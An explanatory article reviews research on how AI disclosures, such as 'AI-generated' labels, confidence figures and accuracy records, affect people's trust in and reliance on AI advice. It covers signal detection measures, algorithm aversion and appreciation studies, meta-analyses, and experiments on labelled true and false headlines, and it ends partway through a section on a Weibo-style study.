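# AI disclosures that calibrate trust instead of lowering it across the board

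## What it means for a disclosure to calibrate trust

An AI disclosure is a notice about the part that artificial intelligence played in something a person reads, sees or hears. The shortest disclosures only label content as produced by AI, like an "AI-generated" tag on a photograph. Longer ones explain which parts a person wrote and who checked them, or warn that a chatbot can make mistakes. Some concern reliability, such as a record of how often the system has been right, a confidence percentage beside a particular answer, a phrase like "I'm not sure", or a link to a source. A right to know may be reason enough for these notices, but many also reflect the hope that people who know where an answer came from will judge better how far to depend on it.

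A disclosure calibrates trust if it leads people to accept fewer false statements without rejecting more true ones, or to accept more true statements without accepting more false ones. If a label makes readers doubt everything that bears it, they will reject some false statements they would otherwise have believed, but they will also reject some true ones. They become more suspicious without getting any better at telling true from false.

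### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on older machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Experiments on AI advice usually measure trust with a questionnaire, asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Reliance is behaviour, meaning what people then do with the advice, such as following it, adjusting towards it, checking it or rejecting it.

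People over-rely on AI advice when they follow it even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it even though it is right. Lee and See describe both errors with other kinds of automation. In two cases of over-reliance, the pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take over while the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let her drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until she ran aground. In a case of under-reliance, paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

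Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts her bank adviser but still concludes that following his advice is her best option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of how much they would rely on a system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A disclosure that lowers trust scores by half a point may therefore change what people do considerably or hardly at all.

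Lee and See also separated several ways in which trust can match a machine's abilities. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the overall correspondence between the two. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes high capability from low, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. A reader who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and gives every answer exactly 80% trust, is well calibrated in the narrow sense. She still has no idea which fifth of the answers to throw out. Calibrated trust in the fuller sense includes resolution and specificity: it is higher where the system is more often right and lower where it is more often wrong. (A confidence score can also be well or badly calibrated, but that is a fact about the number and not about its reader.)

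### Threshold and discrimination

Psychologists use signal detection theory as a standard way to separate suspicion from skill. The theory describes an observer who must pick out a faint signal against noise, but it also applies to a reader who must pick out right answers among wrong ones. Right answers tend to seem more convincing to her, but the two groups overlap in how convincing they are, since some wrong answers are fluent and some right ones sound odd. She accepts any answer convincing enough to clear her acceptance threshold.

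A disclosure can raise the threshold, so that every answer has to be more convincing than before. It can also improve discrimination by helping her tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by marking the answers that are likely to be wrong. Many disclosures may do both to some degree.

Two rates are enough to tell the effects apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI advisers by taking the hit rate, H, as the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, as the share of incorrect advice that they accept. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are then:

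- sensitivity (discrimination): d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, or bias (the threshold): c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. A positive c means a strict threshold, and a negative c means a lenient one. For simplicity, the formulas assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they are, which may not hold.

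The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a nurse checking a dose should be stricter than someone choosing a film. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates Lee and See's idea in these terms, describing over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A label that only raises the threshold can therefore still help if readers were too lenient to begin with.

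### A worked example

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. With no disclosure, a reader accepts 90% of the right answers (72) and 70% of the wrong ones (14). She works out the remaining 14 answers herself and gets half of them right, so she ends with 72 + 7 = 79 right answers. The table compares this result with the results under two imaginary labels, then repeats the calculation for a system that is right only 40 times in 100.

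| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final right answers, system right 80 in 100 | Final right answers, system right 40 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 90% | 70% | 79 | 47 |
| Label that only raises the threshold | 75% | 47% | about 75 | about 51 |
| Label that improves discrimination | 90% | 40% | 82 | 56 |

With the good system, the threshold-raising label leaves the reader worse off. She rejects 12 more right answers and only about 5 more wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she gets the question right half the time, whether or not that answer was right, so she loses more than she gains. With the bad system, the same label produces the same acceptance rates but leads her to reject 6 more right answers and about 14 more wrong ones, so she comes out ahead. The label helps if the system is right less than about 61 times in 100 and does harm if it is right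 more often.

Her own ability matters too. If she could solve 80% of the rejected questions herself instead of 50%, the threshold-raising label would help even with the good system, taking her from about 83 right answers to between 84 and 85. So whether people ought to trust AI less depends on how good the system is and how good they are without it. The label that improves discrimination, however, helps in both columns. At the 50% rate, it is also the only condition in which she does better than by accepting everything from the good system, which would give her 80 right answers.

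The label in the middle row makes people's threshold for acceptance stricter, moving c from −0.90 to −0.30, but leaves d′ almost unchanged, at about 0.76 without the label and 0.75 with it. The gap between the two acceptance rates still widens, from 20 points (90 minus 70) to 28 (75 minus 47), so a reader who looks only at that gap might wrongly conclude that the label sharpened people's judgement. The label in the bottom row doubles d′, to about 1.53, and also makes the threshold somewhat stricter.

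The same numbers show why some common experimental designs cannot detect calibration. If a study records only how much people accept on average, the result for the good system is 86% without a disclosure, 69% with the threshold-raising label and 80% with the discriminating one. Both labels appear to reduce trust, and the useful discriminating label appears to have the same effect as the harmful threshold-raising one, only smaller. If a study shows participants only correct answers, as it might if it took a set of good AI-written articles and varied the byline, the threshold-raising label lowers acceptance from 90% to 75% and the discriminating label has no effect. If a study shows only false answers, both labels appear to succeed.

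Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow AI advice when it is correct and not when it is incorrect. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely appropriately. Even among these studies, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. This imbalance is worrying because an intervention that made people reject all advice would score perfectly on over-reliance. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

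### How experiments measure reliance

Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a forecast, experimenters often ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person then travels:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. This measure is behind the terms algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, which describe people giving advice too little or extra weight because it came from an algorithm. Since the weight is neither good nor bad by itself, an experiment on calibration has to compare the weights people give to accurate and inaccurate advice.

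For questions with right and wrong answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that also need a first answer. Without one, they argue, nobody can tell whether a person followed correct advice because she recognised it as correct or because she already agreed with it. They therefore set aside every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and count two things:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer
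- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her right answer

Perfect reliance scores 1 on both measures. In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of the reviews. Some participants saw an explanation that highlighted the words that most affected the AI's verdict. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance stayed about level (71.9% and 69.5%). Stated trust barely differed (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

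Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the fact that they kept a right answer 71.9% of the time as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice fairly well, but switching almost equally often in both cases looks much more like stubbornness than discernment. With explanations, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they responded at least somewhat differently to the two. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance above the level with word- or feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance below the level with no explanation.

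Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people asked for a first answer may cling to it because they have committed themselves. The procedure also differs from ordinary life, where people don't write their own version of a news story before reading the one with the AI label.

A deeper objection concerns the habit of grading reliance by how each case turned out. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and a reader has no better information, following it is the sensible choice, and on the tenth occasion she has been unlucky and not foolish. Counting that case as over-reliance confuses the two. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with her own first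 judgement, and then work with four scores:

- the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always following the human
- the benchmark: what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing between human and AI case by case
- the constrained benchmark: what she would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to do it
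- the real person's score

The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, which is the number of points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the real score, which is the number of points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining human and AI could add. If the baseline is 80 points, the benchmark 90, the constrained benchmark 88 and the real score 83, the reliance loss is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Telling this person to trust the AI a little more or a little less would recover at most 2 of the 7 lost points.

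Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, and separating reliance loss from discrimination loss changed the diagnosis. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help, and suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted re-arrest. Making them answer before they saw the AI's advice reduced the reliance loss and slightly increased the discrimination loss.

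The third reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which some participants saw the AI's accuracy and others saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but those who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest, only as a presumption, that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This is somewhat puzzling, since an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. The AI was also so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting them.

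### A threshold shift in a real experiment

Final accuracy seems the obvious thing to measure, and 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did so. It too can mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite. If the AI is right with probability P, and a person who cannot tell good advice from bad follows it in a share A of cases, her expected accuracy is

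A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

If people choose at random which of an AI's recommendations to follow, their expected accuracy on two-option decisions rises with the share they follow, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. An intervention can therefore improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and someone follows it in 7 of them, she could get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions right, depending on which cases she picks. Picking at random would give her 58% on average.

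Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with help from an AI. The AI had examined each car's photographs and technical details, and it was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only its overall verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts it reached from the photographs and from the details, with a written explanation for each. One might expect the second group to be better at spotting weak advice.

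Final accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain display to 66.9% with the full one. People accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). With these rates, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 0.31 for the plain display and 0.38 for the full one, so discrimination remained poor, while c fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. Schoeffer and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. People followed the advice in about 65% of cases with the plain display and 74% with the full one, and that increase alone would account for 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained.

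The evidence is firmer for correct advice than for wrong advice, which each participant saw in only four cases. Mishra and colleagues tested four versions of the display and found no statistically significant differences among them in how often participants overrode wrong advice (p = .218). When they combined the groups, participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice significantly less often than those who did not (35.8% versus 41.9%, p = .040).

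The drop came from the cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict didn't change what people did. The added information lowered the threshold, whereas a warning would be expected to raise it, and this helped only because the AI was better at the task than the people using it. Even so, participants would have scored 75% if they had copied the overall verdict every time.

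## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for forecasting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better. Later reviews had similar results, but psychologists came to believe that most people would still prefer the human expert.

A notice that AI wrote something changes only what readers think of its source. If readers judge machines as a class, those who distrust them will need more convincing to accept the text, and those who are impressed by them will need less, whether or not the text is reliable. The two best-known sets of experiments on whether people distrust or favor algorithms seem to give opposite answers.

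### After watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real former students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how each had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. The model used the same facts to forecast the students' ranks. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

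Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the outcomes. Others saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. The model was imperfect, but its forecasts correlated more strongly with the real results (0.53) than the participants' own did (0.16). In every group, participants could expect to earn more by choosing the model.

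People who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. The reported test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. In three of the other studies, the gap was between 13 and 25 points. Two of these three used a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing air passengers, and people's errors on it were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the third, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, so pride in their own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation.

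Of the people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. These people still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

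After making their final forecasts in the first study, participants estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own came within five percentiles of the truth. The bottom row shows the actual rates, calculated from the average bonus each would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Expected of the model | Expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither's results | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own results | 48% | 27% |
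| Only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

Everyone greatly overestimated both the model's accuracy and their own. People who had watched only the model judged its accuracy most realistically, but they still expected to be right 33% of the time themselves, more than twice the real rate. Because they chose between the model and themselves by comparing the two, their more realistic view of the model led them to choose worse.

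Beliefs about accuracy do not fully explain algorithm aversion. Participants who had seen both the model and the human perform still rated the model slightly above themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had watched the model perform.

### The same advice under two names

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the figure was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates.

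Logg and colleagues measured how much weight people gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). They then repeated the comparison with forecasts of next week's song chart, predictions of how attractive or funny one stranger would find another, and the photograph again.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
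| Rank of songs in the chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph again, with students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every case, people moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result for attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight, which was wrong in both direction and size.

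In a further experiment, 671 participants preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they relied too little on both and fell further short with the algorithm.

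The preference also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and had 403 people choose, before seeing any results, whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than in another participant (2.53).

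To compare experts with the public, Logg and colleagues gave 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph and three forecasting questions, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

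### How both results can be true

The experiments conflict much less than their titles do. Logg's participants never learned how well the algorithm had done. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's studies, the people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human forecaster or were about evenly split. They complain that later writers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, when its main finding is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err.

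In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, watching the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it every time, while watching a human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one study of four. Participants also thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this might reasonably expect a model to keep making the same errors and a person to correct theirs. That could explain the difference, but the studies did not test it.

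Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, which Dietvorst has since worked on with the doctoral student Soaham Bharti. They suggest that in uncertain tasks, people accept a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, and so may prefer human forecasters, who vary more. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 data, in which every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. The explanation could still hold if people judge the chance of a very good forecast differently from the chance of a perfect one.

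People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is a stranger's judgment or their own. That change alone produced the 22-point drop in Logg's airline experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the bonus easier to win by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles instead of 5. Participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, although they were no less confident in the model.

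The remaining explanation is the kind of task. Many people think machines are objective, consistent and good with facts and numbers, and for the same reasons poor at anything that needs feeling or intuition. Some researchers call the favourable half of this belief the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that leads people to assume output is accurate because a machine produced it. Dietvorst's participants held a version of this belief, rating the model better than people at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common kind of answer (42%) described mathematics or calculation.

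If people think this way, they should welcome algorithms for some tasks and avoid them for others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they ran online advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were close, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm.

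Finance and dating differ in many ways, so Castelo and colleagues ran another experiment with a single task, predicting a stock index with an algorithm's help. They told some participants that prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices follow feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap nearly closed (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. A few sentences were enough to change people's beliefs about the task and the algorithm, and both beliefs affected how much they relied on it.

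Logg's attraction experiment is a problem for this account because people preferred the algorithm even though judging romantic chemistry is highly subjective. The difference may lie in what participants had to do. Logg and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100 about two strangers, which makes attraction seem measurable, while the dating advertisement offered readers advice about their own lives.

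### What the meta-analyses add

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example where both conditions hold. It gives therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as cases where people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

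The results fit the proposal. Qin and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, the difference between average responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring AI. Where AI seemed capable and people did not want personal treatment, d was 0.27, compared with −0.50 elsewhere. Capability alone was not enough, since d was −0.43, with eight outliers removed, for tasks where AI seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment.

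The account predicts averages much better than single cases. Even for capable AI on impersonal tasks, four in five new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some experiments of this type will still find aversion. The measure of capability is also indirect because, as MIT Sloan explains, coders judged how capable AI was at each task. Their judgements stood in for the beliefs of the original participants, some of whom took part as long ago as 2000.

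Qin and colleagues also tested something close to the objective-task explanation. Their coders rated how much each of 93 decisions involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion, but neither rating helped predict where people would prefer AI. For highly analytical tasks with little need for personal treatment, the average was slightly against AI, at −0.20. So the kind of task probably matters because it affects how capable people think the machine is. This is compatible with Castelo and colleagues' finding that making a task seem more objective also made people think algorithms were more effective at it.

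*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades of research on consumers. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent. Responses to AI were most negative in areas such as transport and public safety, and least negative in business and management.

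Aversion has also shrunk over time, most clearly in judgements of performance and competence, where Zehnle and colleagues found it close to zero in the most recent years. The decline was especially marked from 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, according to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, Valenzuela's business school. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) varied what people knew about whether a human or an algorithm had answered objective and subjective economic questions, and found no general preference for the human answers. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' analysis date from 2022, so its −0.50 may well overstate how negatively people respond to AI now.

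How much aversion researchers find depends partly on how they design the study. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when each participant saw only one source than when the same person judged both, and a stronger preference in attitudes than in behaviour. People who read a labelled article online usually have no human-written version to compare it with, so experiments that show each person one source are the better guide to most disclosures.

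The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI in robot form. The findings may differ because the meta-analyses drew on different collections of studies, one focused on consumers and the other covering many kinds of decisions.

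Attitudes to machines were also mixed in two more specialised reviews. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from marketing and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents yet value their performance. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that aversion weakened or reversed in standardised hotels and in very embarrassing situations, where travellers liked that a machine would not judge them.

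### What to expect when a disclosure names AI

Most of these studies compare sources rather than right and wrong advice, so they cannot show whether naming AI calibrates trust. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster before seeing any of the forecasts that would count, so they could not accept the good forecasts and reject the bad ones. Logg's advice on the photograph was almost exactly right. One of her forecasts was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that governments would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the deadline, and they did impose them. But the analysis of accuracy combined this forecast with two better ones.

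The results do support some predictions. Suppose a reader guesses that the man in Logg's photograph weighs 144 pounds, when he really weighs 164, and that the source of the advice affects her as it affected the average participant. If the advice is a correct 164, she ends at 150 when she thinks it came from people and at 153 when she thinks it came from an algorithm. The algorithm's name has made her 3 pounds more accurate. If the advice is a hopeless 104, she ends at 132 or at 126, and the same name has made her 6 pounds less accurate. (She might of course notice that 104 is absurd and ignore it under either name.)

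Readers are therefore most likely to over-trust poor AI output when the task looks like calculation, when they think AI is more capable than the person who would otherwise do it, and when they rarely find out that an answer was wrong. A long-range economic forecast meets all three conditions. Its errors may take years to appear, and until then a bad forecast could be more persuasive when attributed to AI than when attributed to an unnamed analyst.

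Disclosing that AI produced something will probably make people discount it, even when it is accurate, if they doubt the machine's ability or want someone to consider their individual circumstances, as they might with advice about a relationship or a diagnosis. Readers who have recently seen AI make mistakes will probably do the same, even if they know it makes fewer than people do. If the security professionals are typical, experts may reject accurate advice regardless of what the disclosure says about its source. The effect on news and social media posts is harder to predict, because AI seems suited to reporting a football score but not to commenting on an election.

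A disclosure about errors could backfire, as Dietvorst's feedback did. Readers who learn how often an AI system fails, but not how often the human alternative does, may judge the AI more accurately and then switch to something worse.

Merely naming AI as the source could help people tell right output from wrong if AI is better at the tasks for which people trust it. The label would then raise acceptance on tasks where the output is usually right and lower it on tasks where the output is usually wrong. This depends on people's beliefs about AI keeping up with its abilities, and Castelo and colleagues thought as early as 2019 that the common belief that machines lack "soft skills" was becoming less accurate. Within a single task, the label cannot help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same on both.

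## The bare label "AI-generated" on true and false content

The bare label "AI-generated" can help a reader judge whether an item is true if the AI-generated items she sees are false more often than the others. The clearest case is a faked photograph of a riot, because an AI-generated picture is no evidence that the riot happened. The truth of a written headline, however, doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. If the AI-written headlines in her feed are as reliable as the rest, trusting them less means she will believe fewer false headlines but also doubt more true ones.

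### True and false headlines

For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed about 2,000 Americans 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts in late summer 2023. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were false ones from fact-checking websites. Each story had its original headline and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. The AI-written headlines were false exactly as often as the human-written ones, so AI authorship was no clue to whether a headline was true. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the AI-written headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI-written and half of the human-written ones. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was, from 1 ("Certainly False") to 6 ("Certainly True"), or how likely they would be to share it.

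Labelling all the AI-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and similar for human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones, so the drop was roughly a sixth of that gap. The label made participants slightly more sceptical of the headlines that carried it but did not change how well they told true from false.

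Without labels, participants also rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, although both told the same stories. The label roughly cancelled that advantage. It lowered ratings of true stories as much as ratings of false ones, though readers may be right to give smooth wording less weight.

Another group saw false headlines labelled "False" and no AI labels. Altay and Gilardi estimate this label's effect, averaged over accuracy and sharing, at 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label. Its placement matters more than the size of its effect, because it appeared only on false headlines. Ratings of the unlabelled true headlines did not detectably change, so the gap in perceived accuracy between true and false headlines grew from 1.32 points to about 1.9. However, someone has to check a story before a platform can label it false, whereas an AI label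 requires only knowing how the story was made, which is itself hard to establish.

### What readers took the label to mean

In a second experiment, in March 2024, Altay and Gilardi gave some of their roughly 3,000 American and British participants a definition of "AI-generated". In the mildest definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. In the middle one, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

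The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points without a definition and by 0.08 with the strongest definition, compared with no label. These two effects are statistically the same. The label had no detectable effect with either of the milder definitions. People who get no explanation therefore respond much like people who are told that AI did all the work. When Altay and Gilardi asked participants directly what the label meant, participants agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale). They tended to disagree that AI had picked the topic (3.29), so they probably assumed automatic writing more than automatic editing.

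This makes the bare label misleading. Altay and Gilardi note that major news organisations mostly use AI under supervision, for jobs such as summarising and drafting. A reader who sees the label on such an article trusts it less because of something that did not happen. Correcting her would remove an undeserved penalty, but it would not by itself help her identify false headlines, which would presumably regain credibility too.

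### How far the doubt spreads

Altay and Gilardi recruited people who had signed up for paid online studies. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better. In mid-2024, each participant read one article about universal basic income on a page that resembled the BBC's news site. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

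The label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of its range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy (by 0.096 points on a four-point scale). It did not change support for the policy or concern about misinformation in general. Wang and colleagues did not vary whether the article was true, so their experiment cannot show whether the label affects how well readers tell true content from false.

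One label did not make people suspicious of online news as a whole, which is reassuring, but it also had no effect on policy support, which is less so. If the article had been false, readers would have rated it a little less accurate and might still have formed the same opinions. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, so people can apparently doubt an author and still find the argument convincing.

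Wang and colleagues also had half of their participants first read a short passage explaining what generative AI is and that news media had begun to use it. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the accuracy penalty by 0.160 points, which implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 without the passage and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest the passage made AI writing seem more normal. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, it may well be smaller now.

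### A label that helped false posts

So far the label has affected true and false items in the same way. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, report a worse result. Between March and May 2024 they showed 433 people in China eight popular-science posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from articles debunking a rumour and four from the rumours. A red line reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" appeared at random above some of the posts, and participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

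Lin and Zhang's statistical model uses correct posts with the label as its baseline. Correct posts without the label scored 0.209 higher. False posts with the label scored 0.087 higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. For false posts without the label, the difference from the baseline is the sum of these two figures and an interaction term of −0.922, which gives 0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = −0.626. The table restates these results with correct posts without the label as the baseline.

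| | Correct posts | False posts | Gap between correct and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| With the label | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Change due to the label | −0.21 | +0.71 | −0.92 |

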